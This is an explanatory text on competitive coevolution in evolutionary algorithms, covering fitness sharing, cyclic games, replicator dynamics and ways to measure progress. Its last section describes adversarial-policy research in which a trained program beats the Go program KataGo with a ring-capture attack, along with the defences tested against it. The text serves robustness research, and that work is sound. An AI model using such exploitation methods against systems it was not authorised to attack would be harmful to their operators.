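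A host can earn a high shared score and still lose most of its contests. If ten hosts each beat the same nine parasites, each scores 0.9. An eleventh host that beats only a tenth parasite scores 1, although it loses nine contests out of ten. Lubberts and Miikkulainen therefore use shared scores to choose parents, but they pick the player with the most wins when they store a champion from each generation as a future opponent.

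Sharing also changes the cycle between the flawed sorting networks X and Y in the previous section. Suppose that the networks that pass a parasite's test split one point between them, while the parasites score as before. From the same start, with X at 80% and the parasites evenly divided, X's share changes as follows:

| Generation | Share of X, plain scores | Share of X, shared scores |
|---|---|---|
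| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 6% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 80% |
| 6 | 50% | 80% |

With plain scores, X falls to 0.4% of the population. In a population of 100 networks, that is less than one network, so X would probably die out. With shared scores, X stays between 20% and 80%. The two networks still alternate as the more common one, and neither gets any better at sorting, but both remain available as parents.

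### Does it help?

Rosin and Belew tested competitive fitness sharing on 3-D tic-tac-toe and on Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from piles. In the same paper, they introduced shared sampling and the hall of fame. Shared sampling saves time by testing hosts against only some of the parasites. It starts with the parasite that won most often in the previous generation, then adds others that did well where the first did badly. The hall of fame keeps past champions as opponents.

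Lubberts and Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to play Go on a small board. To measure what each method contributed, they switched off one method at a time and counted how many generations the networks took, on average, to beat a program called gnugo.

| Method switched off | Generations needed to beat gnugo |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Hall of fame | 12 |
| Shared sampling | 20 |
| Competitive fitness sharing | 29 |

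Removing sharing slowed the networks' learning most, to about a quarter of its original speed. But gnugo was a weak opponent, apparently because it wasn't designed for such small boards, and every version of the system eventually beat it. So the experiment shows that sharing sped up early learning, but not that it produced stronger players in the end. Lubberts and Miikkulainen don't report how much the results varied between runs.

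Later designers have used the three methods together. *Co-evolving Real-Time Strategy Game Micro* (2018) applies them to controlling units in battle and includes sharing to keep unusual strategies from dying out too early.

Williams's comparison in the previous section isolates the effect of sharing better, because formulas were tested on the same 676 fixed points whether or not they split the credit for each one. Sharing probably helped, but much less than letting the tests evolve.

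### Who controls the dependence?

Fitness can depend on the population even when the task is fixed. Williams's 676 points never changed, and a given formula always solved the same ones, but its fitness under sharing still depended on how many other formulas solved them.

The designer keeps control despite this dependence. In the example with two niches, the designer can calculate the split of 60 and 30 before the run and can change it by adjusting the radius or the value of a niche. In the immune-system model, choosing a sample of two or of ten determines whether generalists or specialists evolve. The population's makeup affects each individual's fitness, but through a rule the designer wrote to preserve several solutions.

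Such predictions are harder when the tests evolve too. The designer still sets the reward for beating parasite j at 1/N_j, but which parasites are present now depends on evolution. If parasite 3 dies out, host D's fitness drops from 1 to 0, even though neither D's play nor the scoring rule has changed.

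## When does relative scoring change the direction of selection?

In the last example of the previous section, parasite 3 dies out and host D's fitness drops from 1 to 0. The other hosts keep their fitness, so D goes from first place to last. If all four hosts had lost the same amount, D would still be first. Selection depends on differences in fitness, so a change in the population affects selection only if it changes those differences.

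From the formula for average payoff, the gap between types i and j is

f_i − f_j = Σ_k p_k (A_ik − A_jk)

Each term compares how i and j do against the same opponent k, weighted by how common k is. If i's lead over j is the same against every opponent, the mix of opponents can't affect the gap. If i does better than j against every opponent, by amounts that vary, the mix affects the size of the gap but not its sign. If i does better against some opponents and j against others, selection can favour either one, depending on which opponents are common.

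### Three strengths of population dependence

In the strength contest from the first section, A_ij = r_i − r_j, where r_i is agent i's strength. The gap between two agents' fitnesses is also r_i − r_j, whoever else is in the population, so selection acts as if r were a fixed fitness. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call such games transitive in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, and point out that the choice of opponent doesn't change which agent comes out best.

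Now suppose two sorting programs try the same 100 lists. The one that sorts more of them gets a payoff of 1, and the other gets −1. The population contains programs that sort 90, 70 and 40 lists.

| Shares of the 90, 70 and 40 programs | Fitness of the 90 program | Fitness of the 70 program | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0.9 |

The better program always has the higher fitness, but its lead is more than four times as large in the second population. Both programs beat the weakest one, so only their contests with each other and with their own kind separate them. The population therefore changes how strongly selection acts, but not which program it favours.

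Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players, assume a smoother version of the same pattern. A player's chance of winning rises along an S-shaped curve as their rating increases relative to their opponent's. On a scale where a one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning, players rated 1 and 2 win 73% and 88% of games against an opponent rated 0, but 99.8% and 99.9% against an opponent rated −5. Balduzzi and colleagues call games of this kind monotonic, and note that an agent learns almost nothing by training against a much weaker opponent.

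In rock-paper-scissors, the mix of strategies in the population can reverse the direction of selection. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, rock's fitness minus paper's is 3s − 1, where s is the share of scissors. Paper beats rock every time they meet, but rock has the higher fitness whenever scissors make up more than a third of the population. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe a natural case in the side-blotched lizard, which has three mating strategies. Each does better than one of the others when that other is prevalent: territorial lizards do better than mate-guarders, mate-guarders better than sneakers, and sneakers better than territorial lizards.

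Every cycle allows such reversals. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, then a scores higher than b against opponents a and b, but lower against c. Selection therefore favours b over a when c is common enough in the population.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. With only two types, selection can't reverse direction in such a game, because the fitness gap between the types is always A_12, whatever their shares. Selection between hawks and doves can reverse without a third type because their game isn't zero-sum. Two hawks that fight both lose on average.

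### Why a strict ranking isn't enough

Selection can also reverse when the agents have a strict order, with no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of games with three players in which player 1 usually beats players 2 and 3, and player 2 usually beats player 3, but the margins can differ. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of games against each opponent, while player 2 wins 95% against player 3. Player 2 then averages 70% across its two opponents and player 1 averages 55%, so selection on average win rate favors player 2.

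Player 1 wins slightly more than half of its games against player 2, but player 2 beats player 3 far more often than player 1 does. If fitness is the average chance of winning, player 1's fitness minus player 2's is 0.05 − 0.45p₃, where p₃ is player 3's share of the population. Player 2 therefore has the higher fitness whenever player 3 makes up more than a ninth of the population. Elo ratings from an equal number of games between each pair would also put player 2 first.

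This reversal is temporary. Player 3 has the lowest fitness in every mixture, so it dies out, and player 1 then gains on player 2. In a small population, though, player 1 might disappear before that happens.

Metz and Geritz's test, which ranks types by which can invade which, doesn't detect the reversal. It checks whether a newcomer can spread in a population that has already settled, and players 2 and 3 can't settle together. But an evolutionary algorithm usually starts with many types at once.

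### The replicator equation

The replicator equation describes how the shares of the types change over time:

dp_i/dt = p_i (f_i − f̄)

Here dp_i/dt is the rate at which type i's share changes, and f̄ is the population's mean fitness. A type spreads if its fitness is above the mean and declines if it is below. The equation assumes continuous time and an infinite population. It leaves out mutation, so no new types appear.

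If payoffs are differences in a rating r, then f_i − f̄ equals r_i minus the average rating, so the equation is the same as for a fixed fitness r. The ratio of two types' shares changes by a factor of e^((r_i − r_j)t) in time t, whatever else is in the population.

Now consider rock-paper-scissors with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Type | Share | Fitness | Rate of change of share |
|---|---|---|---|
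| Rock | 0.5 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 | −0.05 |
| Paper | 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Scissors | 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | −0.04 |

Paper spreads because rock is common. Once paper outnumbers rock, scissors has positive fitness and starts to spread too, which later brings rock back.

The mean fitness is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0. It is zero for any shares, because both players in a contest belong to the population and one gains what the other loses. If a designer awards 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, the mean is always 0.5 for the same reason.

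### Why the shares circle or spiral

Under the replicator equation, the three shares follow a closed loop. Their product stays constant because its growth rate is the sum of the three fitnesses, which is always zero in rock-paper-scissors. In the example, the product is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. Each share rises to about 52% and falls to about 18%, but the population never settles at one third of each type.

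An algorithm that works in generations behaves differently. With a base fitness of 2, the next generation has shares of 0.475, 0.345 and 0.18, and their product is about 0.0295. This is the previous product multiplied by 0.95 × 1.15 × 0.9, or about 0.983. These three factors average 1, and the product of positive numbers that average 1 is less than 1 unless they are all equal. The product of the shares therefore falls every generation, and the population moves outward to loops where the rarest type becomes rarer.

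The population spirals outward because fitness stays fixed for a whole generation while the population moves. Each generation is a straight step along the tangent to the loop, so it ends outside the loop. A higher base fitness weakens selection, which makes the steps smaller and keeps them closer to the loop. With a base fitness of 2, a small departure from the even mix grows about 2.4-fold during each cycle of about 22 generations. With a base fitness of 20, a cycle takes about 218 generations and the departure grows by less than 10%.

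In a finite population, the spiral ends when one type disappears. If scissors die out, for example, nothing beats paper, and paper replaces rock.

### Mean fitness with and without fixed fitness

Under the replicator equation with fixed fitness, mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness in the population. Suppose three types had fixed fitnesses of −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, and population shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The variance would be 0.04, so mean fitness would initially rise at a rate of 0.04 per unit of time. It would keep rising toward 0.3 as the best type took over.

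In rock-paper-scissors, the same shift towards paper also changes which opponents each strategy meets. Rock now meets more paper and fewer scissors, so its fitness falls, while the fitness of scissors rises. Together, these changes lower the population's mean fitness by 0.04 per unit of time, which exactly cancels the gain.

Dieckmann and Ferrière connect this loss to a puzzle in Fisher's work. Fisher's theorem predicts steadily rising fitness, but a population's mean fitness can't keep rising forever. Fisher therefore assumed that a "deterioration" of the environment, for instance through harmful mutations or a changing climate, offset the gains from selection. Dieckmann and Ferrière argue that the deterioration comes from the changing makeup of the evolving population itself.

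The mean score also stays at zero when payoffs are differences in ratings, even though the average rating rises. A population's mean score in a zero-sum contest therefore doesn't show whether agents are improving or cycling.

### Splitting a game into transitive and cyclic parts

Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. An agent's rating is its average payoff against all the agents, including a draw against itself. The transitive part of a payoff is the difference between the two agents' ratings, and the cyclic part is what remains. In the cyclic game, each agent's average payoff is zero.

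Suppose a beats b by 3, b beats c by 3, and a and c draw. The average payoffs, and so the ratings, are 1 for a, 0 for b and −1 for c.

| Match | Payoff | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| b against c | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| a against c | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The ratings predict that a beats c by 2. They actually draw, so in the cyclic part c beats a by 2, which completes a cycle. The size of each part is measured by its sum of squares, which is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 for the transitive part and 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 for the cyclic part. The sum for the payoffs is 9 + 9 + 0 = 18, so one third of the squared payoff is transitive.

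A large cyclic part doesn't mean the population will cycle. If this population starts with equal shares, the replicator equation takes it to about 87% a and 13% c, with b extinct, even though c has the lowest rating and b the middle one. Agent a spreads at b's expense, and once a outnumbers c, b loses more to a than it gains from c. Agent c survives because it draws with a, the only other agent left once b has gone.

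The cyclic part can also be positive when no cycle exists. If three agents have a strict order and every win is worth 1, one ninth of the squared payoff is cyclic. This is because the top agent gets 1 for beating either of the others, while a difference in ratings would give it more for beating the weakest. The size of the cyclic part therefore depends on how the designer measures an advantage. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) lists three possible measures: expected payoff, the probability of winning minus a half, and the log odds of winning. If results follow the Elo model exactly, the log odds are purely transitive, but the winning probabilities are not.

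The ratings also depend on which agents the designer includes. With three copies of c, the ratings in the example become 0.6 for a, 1.2 for b and −0.6 for each c, so b moves ahead of a. A rating is an agent's fitness in a population where all the listed agents are equally common. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes averaging over a Nash equilibrium instead, here a mix of agents that no agent beats on average. Adding copies of an agent then doesn't change the ratings.

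A more general form of the split also applies to games that aren't zero-sum. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) separates a game into a potential part, a harmonic part and a part that doesn't affect the players' choices. The potential part behaves like a landscape that all the players climb together. It is zero in rock-paper-scissors.

### How real games divide

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the balance between the two parts changes with skill. Very weak players lose to nearly everyone and very strong ones beat nearly everyone, so both groups have a clear order. Many players in between are about equally good overall but have different styles, and some styles beat others in cycles. If height represents skill and width the amount of cycling, the game is shaped like a spinning top.

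To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues first found a mix of strategies that no other strategy beats on average. They grouped the strategies in that mix into one cluster, removed them, and repeated the procedure with the rest. In a strictly ordered game, every cluster contains one strategy, while rock-paper-scissors has a single cluster of three. A large cluster therefore indicates a lot of cycling at that level of skill.

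All nine games that Czarnecki and colleagues studied had the predicted shape. Eight were board games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each board game, they created about 1,000 players from search programs that varied in how far they looked ahead and in their random choices. Some of the programs tried to lose, so that the sample would include the weakest players, at the bottom of the spinning top.

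The ninth game was StarCraft II, a strategy video game. Its data came from 900 agents produced while training AlphaStar, an AI system that learned by playing against versions of itself. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that this sample is heavily skewed. Later agents were trained to beat the earliest ones, which never learned to defend themselves, so the earliest agents look as if they were designed to lose. The shape may therefore describe AlphaStar's training better than StarCraft II.

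Some games, such as Colonel Blotto, don't look like spinning tops. In Blotto, players divide a fixed number of units among several fields, and the player with more units on a field wins it. The clusters grow larger with skill because a strong player has to be unpredictable about which fields get the most units. In a population of Blotto players, selection could keep changing direction even at the highest level.

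Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Each player in their construction uses its early moves to signal an identification number. The players then look up who is supposed to win and play accordingly. The cycle shows how complicated the full set of strategies is, but its players are weak, and an evolving population is unlikely to produce them.

Records of human games also fit the pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counts the three-way cycles each strategy belongs to in games from two online chess sites and finds the spinning-top shape. *JiangJun* (2023) does a similar count on more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Most cycles involve strategies that win between 40% and 60% of the time.

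Cycle counts are weaker evidence than the clusters, though, because average players can belong to more cycles than very strong or very weak ones. To belong to a three-way cycle, a player has to beat one member and lose to the other. Against 100 opponents, a player with 50 wins and 50 losses can belong to at most 2,500 cycles, and one with 90 wins and 10 losses to at most 900. The counts would therefore show some bulge in the middle even if the results were random.

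If the spinning-top shape is right, the direction of selection should depend most on who else is in the population when agents are mediocre, and less when they are strong.

### Disc games and coupled oscillators

The disc game, which Balduzzi and colleagues use as an example of a cyclic game, represents each agent i as a point on a plane with coordinates u_i and v_i. The payoff is

A_ij = u_i v_j − v_i u_j

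Rock-paper-scissors is a disc game with three points evenly spaced around a circle centred on the origin. If every agent instead has v = 1, the payoff is u_i − u_j, the difference in ratings. Bertrand and colleagues show that the game is cyclic if the origin lies inside the polygon that the points span, and that the agents have a strict order if the origin lies outside it.

Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, show that any symmetric zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies is a sum of disc games. Each agent then has one pair of coordinates for every disc game in the sum. For a single disc game, the replicator equation has solutions of the form

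ln p_i(t) = ln p_i(0) + a(t) u_i + b(t) v_i

The numbers a and b are the same for every agent, so they determine how the whole population changes. When a is large, agents with a large u are common and lose to agents with a very negative v, so b falls. As agents with a negative v spread, agents with a small u do better, so a falls too. The two numbers behave like the position and momentum of a pendulum. With several disc games, each game's a and b form an oscillator, and the oscillators affect one another because they all act on the same population.

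This result has several conditions:

- The game is symmetric and zero-sum, and the population is very large and changes continuously without mutation.
- The reduction is exact if a finite number of disc games makes up the whole game. Otherwise it is an approximation, which adding more disc games can make as accurate as needed.
- The population keeps oscillating only if some mix of all the types gives each of them the same fitness. If no such mix exists, some types die out. In a purely transitive game, for example, the best type takes over.

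With one disc game, the population repeats the same cycle exactly. With more, it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, but the path in between can be chaotic. In both cases, Lechon-Alonso and colleagues prove that any continuous measure of the population's makeup that never falls must stay constant. A measure that rose would have to fall again when the population returned. Selection among the existing types therefore can't steadily improve anything about the population. Mutation could still introduce a better type, but the equation doesn't include mutation.

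The cycles may also stop under other assumptions. Costa, Czuppon and Forien (2026), in *Eco-evolutionary cycles in a matching type predator-prey interaction*, model two types of prey and two types of predator, each specialising in one type of prey, much as parasites x and y specialised in networks X and Y. Earlier models without competition within each species typically produced lasting oscillations. When Costa and colleagues added such competition, the types could still replace one another for a while, but the population eventually settled, in some cases with all four types present.

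### How the selection method changes the outcome

In the replicator equation, a type's growth rate is proportional to the difference between its fitness and the mean. Many evolutionary algorithms use only the ranking of the scores. If the ranking never depends on the population, as with the sorting programs, such an algorithm picks the same parents as it would under a fixed fitness. When the ranking can reverse, the choice between proportional and rank-based selection can affect which types survive.

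Truncation selection, for example, discards the lower-scoring half of the population and copies each survivor once. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, paper scores highest and rock second, so all of the paper and two fifths of the rock survive. The next generation is 60% paper and 40% rock. Paper then outscores rock, and the following generation is all paper. Selection in proportion to fitness, with a base fitness of 2, would still have all three types after two generations.

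Truncation removed scissors because they scored slightly less than rock, just before the spread of paper would have favoured scissors. From a different starting mix, rock or scissors could take over instead of paper.

Truncation can also prevent a population from settling at an equilibrium. In the hawk–dove game, selection in proportion to fitness leads to half hawks and half doves. Under truncation, a population that starts with 10% hawks goes to 20%, 40%, 80% and 60%, then returns to 20% and repeats the cycle. Ficici, Melnik and Pollack likewise found that the selection method changes where a coevolving population ends up.

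The same is true of methods that improve agents by training instead of selecting among them. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues compare three such methods in a disc game. An agent that trains against its current self moves in a circle, while one that trains against all its past versions spirals outward. When several agents train against the whole current group, the group's centre moves in a circle and each agent makes smaller loops around it.

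## Does winning against current opponents mean real improvement?

A score against current opponents depends on both sides, so a change in the score doesn't show which side changed. In their 2001 paper *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack designed three "number games" to make this visible. In the simplest game, each agent is a number and the larger number wins. The algorithm receives only the result of each game, but an observer can also read the numbers.

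Suppose two populations play this game and both averages rise from 20 to 60. Each population still wins about half of its contests, so its win rate does not reflect the large improvement. If the first population's average then falls to 55 and the second's falls to 45, the first wins more often than before, even though its agents have become worse.

### The Red Queen effect

The Red Queen effect is constant adaptation that leaves relative standing unchanged because the opponents adapt too. The biologist Leigh Van Valen introduced the idea in 1973 to explain his finding that a group of species is about as likely to die out after a long history as after a short one. If species simply accumulated improvements, older groups should be safer. Van Valen proposed that each species' gains are losses for its competitors, predators or prey, which adapt in turn. He named the effect after the Red Queen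 in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

The Red Queen effect doesn't rule out improvement. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, points out that Van Valen used "staying in the same place" to mean staying alive, which a species can do while its abilities improve. The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued in 1979 that modern predators may catch modern prey no more often than Eocene predators caught Eocene prey, but that modern predators might massacre Eocene prey if the two sides have been in an arms race.

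### Tests against ancestors

Biologists can't stage that contest, but computer scientists can save old agents and reuse them. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller did this in the 1990s with simulated pursuers and evaders. After a run, they tested the best pursuer of each generation against the best evader of the same generation and of every earlier one. They displayed the results as a grid of shaded cells, one for each pair of generations.

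Steady progress should produce a smooth gradient, because each agent beats older opponents by wider margins. Regular cycling should produce diagonal stripes, because an agent would beat opponents from a few generations ago, lose to somewhat older ones, and beat still older ones again.

In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) found 22 of these grids in the literature. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular patchwork that resembled tartan. None had regular stripes. Some researchers had taken the tartan pattern as evidence of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock tested whether it was.

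### Cycling

Cartlidge and Bullock coevolved two populations of rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations. In the first experiment, a player was a set of three probabilities, one for each move. The populations cycled through the moves about every 40 generations. Blurring out the small details in the grid revealed diagonal stripes.

In the second experiment, each player was a small program that chose its next move according to its opponent's last one. Most mutations either left a program's play unchanged or changed it abruptly, so the populations' play stayed the same for varying periods and then changed suddenly. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the grid showed a tartan pattern.

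Cartlidge and Bullock then switched selection off, so that every program had the same chance of reproducing. The populations drifted at random, but the grid was again a patchwork. To tell the two cases apart, they had to look at the programs' moves. With selection, whenever the best player in one population favoured rock, the best player in the other soon favoured paper. Without selection, the two populations changed independently. A test against ancestors can therefore show that progress is missing without showing why.

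A cycle in who beats whom can also carry a population downhill. In another of Watson and Pollack's games, each agent is a pair of numbers, and a contest compares only the position where the two agents are closest. Consider this lineage, in which each newcomer beats the agent before it:

| Agent | Opponent it replaces | Deciding position |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | (5, 5) | first, 6 against 5 |
| (4, 4) | (6, 3) | second, 4 against 3 |
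| (5, 2) | (4, 4) | first, 5 against 4 |
| (3, 3) | (5, 2) | second, 3 against 2 |

The lineage wins four contests in a row, yet goes from (5, 5) to (3, 3). Here a test against its ancestors would reveal the decline, because (3, 3) loses to (5, 5).

### Disengagement

If every parasite beats every host, selection can't distinguish between the members of either population. Researchers call this disengagement, or loss of gradient. It is most likely when one side has the easier task.

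In *Learning lessons from the common cold*, Cartlidge and Bullock built such an imbalance into a version of the simplest number game. A host was a string of 100 digits, each 0 or 1, and its strength was its number of 1s. A parasite had two such strings, and its strength was the number of positions where at least one of them had a 1. Random hosts averaged a strength of 50 and random parasites 75. Each population had 25 members, and each agent's score came from contests with five random opponents.

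When parasites gained fitness from every win, both populations improved quickly at first. In a typical run, the parasites pulled so far ahead that the populations were disengaged from about generation 75 to 450. Without selection, random mutation moved the hosts back towards 50 and the parasites back towards 75. Chance occasionally brought the populations close enough for selection to restart, but the parasites soon pulled ahead again. When Cartlidge and Bullock gave the parasites three strings, which raises a random parasite's average to 87.5, the populations disengaged almost at once and stayed disengaged.

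Cartlidge and Bullock took their remedy from biology. The common cold spreads through contact between people, so it does better if its hosts stay well enough to go out. Cartlidge and Bullock changed the parasites' fitness so that it peaked when hosts won 25% of the contests. A parasite that won every contest now left fewer offspring than one that won three quarters. They changed how payoffs were converted to fitness but kept the payoff rule, under which the higher count wins.

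With this change, the typical run with two-string parasites stayed engaged, as did every run with three-string parasites. The hosts reached higher counts than before, and so did the parasites, even though the new rule no longer rewarded parasites for winning as often as possible. Cartlidge and Bullock picked the graphs they show by hand but describe them as representative. They suspect that holding the parasites back may explain why the hosts never reached a perfect 100.

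Cartlidge and Bullock then tried the remedy, moderate parasites, on sorting networks with 13 inputs and 45 exchanges, averaging 30 runs for each setting. In populations of 25, networks that evolved with moderate parasites sorted clearly more of the possible inputs. The benefit shrank in populations of 50 and 100, which fits the explanation, because every member is more likely to beat every opponent by chance when the population is small. They still call the result suggestive, since sorting networks are too complex for them to trace the cause directly.

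Another remedy keeps the strong parasites and uses more of the information in each contest. In *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, Miconi and Channon worked with simulated creatures that compete to grab a box. Their first version counted wins and losses between the two populations, and the populations disengaged badly. They then tested two members of the same population against one shared opponent and counted the higher scorer as the winner, even if both lost to the opponent. This eliminated disengagement, but the method works only if the payoff rule measures how badly an agent lost.

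### Narrow specialisation

Selection preserves only the abilities that current opponents test. Watson and Pollack's remaining game shows how untested abilities can decay unnoticed. Agents again consist of several numbers, but a contest now compares the two agents' numbers at the position where they differ most.

Suppose an agent (50, 10) faces opponents that are all (40, 10). It wins on the first number. If mutation lowers its second number to 2, it still wins, because its lead of 10 on the first number is larger than its deficit of 8 on the second. Its score hasn't changed, so selection does nothing to stop the decay. But an opponent that improves slightly, to (40, 13), beats the mutated agent on the second number, though it would have lost to the original.

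Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, found a similar blind spot in simulated robots they evolved as predators and prey. One of their best predators caught most prey, but one prey moved back and forth in a way that made the predator spin on the spot without catching it.

An opponent can exploit a specialist without being good in general. Miconi found in his experiments that trivial opponents often displaced promising, sophisticated strategies by exploiting a single weakness. The population can therefore get worse when a newcomer beats the current champion.

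### Mediocre stable states

A population can also stop improving while selection is still working. Suppose all the programs in a population of chess players steer towards the same quick draw, so each scores half a point per game. A mutant that leaves this line needs several new skills to win, and without them it loses. Selection then removes it, and the population stays at a low standard.

Some researchers call this mediocre stable state collusion because both sides do reasonably well in it, although no agent needs to intend it. Simione and Nolfi (2019) quote Dawkins and Krebs, who anticipated it by listing "a mutual local optimum" among the possible outcomes of an arms race.

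Pollack and Alan Blair studied when learners escape this trap in their 1998 paper *Co-evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*. They started with a neural network that couldn't play and repeatedly pitted it against a slightly altered copy. If the copy won, they moved the network's settings towards those of the copy. To their surprise, this crude method produced a competitive backgammon player. They think the dice kept pushing the players into unfamiliar positions, which stopped them from settling into a mediocre but stable line of play. The experiment supports that explanation only indirectly, because it didn't test the same game without dice.

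### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi argues that much of the confusion about progress comes from using one word for three things. Whether one agent is better than another depends on which opponents both agents face and how the results are combined, for example as an average score. A direct contest between the two isn't enough to decide which is better. If A beats everyone except Z, and Z beats only A, few designers would prefer Z.

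Miconi therefore compares new agents with their ancestors by testing both against the same set of opponents:

| Kind of progress | New agents do better than their ancestors against |
|---|---|
| Local | their current opponents |
| Historical | all the opponents met so far in the run |
| Global | all possible opponents |

Natural selection directly produces only local progress, which is improvement against current opponents. Designers can encourage historical progress, which is improvement against past opponents, by keeping an archive of those opponents as tests. Designers usually want global progress, which is improvement against all possible opponents, but neither local nor historical progress guarantees it.

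Suppose a game has 100 possible opponents and a run has used ten of them. An early agent beats five of those ten and 60 of the other 90, for a total of 65. A later agent beats all ten but only 40 of the others, for a total of 50. Tests against past opponents would show a clear improvement, although the later agent is worse overall. The past opponents are a biased sample because the later agent's lineage adapted to them.

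Miconi describes an experiment in which Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved robot predators and prey with and without an archive of past champions. The robots that evolved with the archive were better at beating their own ancestors, but in some settings they lost to the robots that had evolved without it.

A fairer test uses opponents that had no part in the agents' evolution. Researchers can generate them at random or take them from separate runs, and the choice affects the result.

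### Random opponents in Othello

If opponents are random strategies, evolution might not need coevolving opponents, because an agent's average score against random strategies is a fixed fitness, apart from sampling error. Siang Yew Chong and colleagues found that Othello players evolved using this score achieved better average results than coevolved ones.

*Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling* (Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues, 2013) examined that finding. Each player was a list of 64 weights, one for each square of the board, and chose the move that led to the best weighted total. The paper compared five ways of choosing opponents, with 120 runs of a million games for each. The one-population methods scored players against one another, while the two-population methods scored them against a second population that evolved to tell good players from bad ones.

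Jaśkowski and colleagues then measured the final players in two ways, against random players and in a tournament among the five methods.

| Opponents during evolution | Average result against random players | Average result in the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Random players only | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Second population and random players | 86.4% | 51.3% |
| Own population and random players | 83.6% | 54.9% |
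| Own population only | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| Second population only | 80.0% | 46.2% |

Players evolved only against random opponents had one of the two best results against random players but finished second to last in the tournament. Random players are mostly weak. Jaśkowski and colleagues generated 500,000 of them, and none scored 80% against other random players, while nearly all the evolved groups exceeded 80% on average. Evolution against such opponents produced players that reliably beat weak opponents but struggled against strong ones.

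Adding random players improved both coevolutionary methods on both measures. Jaśkowski and colleagues suggest that random players may keep a population from losing the ability to beat opponents it no longer meets, but they didn't test this.

The results also make global progress harder to define. An average over all possible opponents mostly reflects play against weak ones, because there are more of them. The ranking of these Othello players therefore depends on which opponents they will face.

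### Four methods compared

Nolfi and Pagliuca estimated global progress by testing agents against opponents from separate runs. Predator and prey split one point, with the predator getting a larger share the sooner it touched the prey. They let the prey drive slightly faster to balance the contest. They ran each of four methods ten times, for 75 billion simulation steps per run.

Three of the four methods draw opponents from archives of past champions. The fourth, Generalist, has no archive and keeps 80 predators and 80 prey. Every 20 generations, it picks ten agents to improve against ten opponents, then tests the results against all 80 opponents. An altered agent replaces an existing one only if it does better on this wider test, which filters out changes that help only against the ten.

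All four methods made progress in the long run. Their later robots usually did better than earlier ones against opponents from both past and future generations. Generalist improved consistently from each phase of evolution to the next, while the other three sometimes got worse. Nolfi and Pagliuca also tested the best predator from each of the 40 runs against the best prey from every run.

| Method | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
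|---|---|---|
| Archive of past champions | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Archive that drops weaker champions | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive shared by ten populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

This is good evidence that an algorithm can avoid endless cycling, at least in this task. It isn't proof of improvement against every possible opponent, because all 40 runs used the same kind of robot, arena and learning method. The predator that spun on the spot came from a Generalist run.

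### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo, an open-source Go program, learned mainly through self-play, which means training against itself or earlier versions of itself. It plays far better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested whether this strength held against a specialized opponent. They froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, specifically to beat it.

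The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could beat it easily. In its most effective attack, it induced KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo didn't recognise the danger until it was too late. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs that the adversary had never trained against, and a human expert learned to use it without a computer's help.

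The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. KataGo's self-play had apparently not explored the part of this cycle that contained the attack. Its improvement during training was real, since it could defeat almost any human or program that tried to play good Go. But a very high average against ordinary opponents didn't protect it from a generally weak opponent trained to find KataGo's mistakes.

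In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Wang and Gleave, tested three defences. The first was already in use, as KataGo's developers had added positions from the ring attack to its training. The second alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, which is a form of competitive coevolution. For the third, they trained a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

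The first two defences worked well against the attacks they had trained on. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | Win rate of the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and defence | 81% |
| Different type of neural network | 78% |

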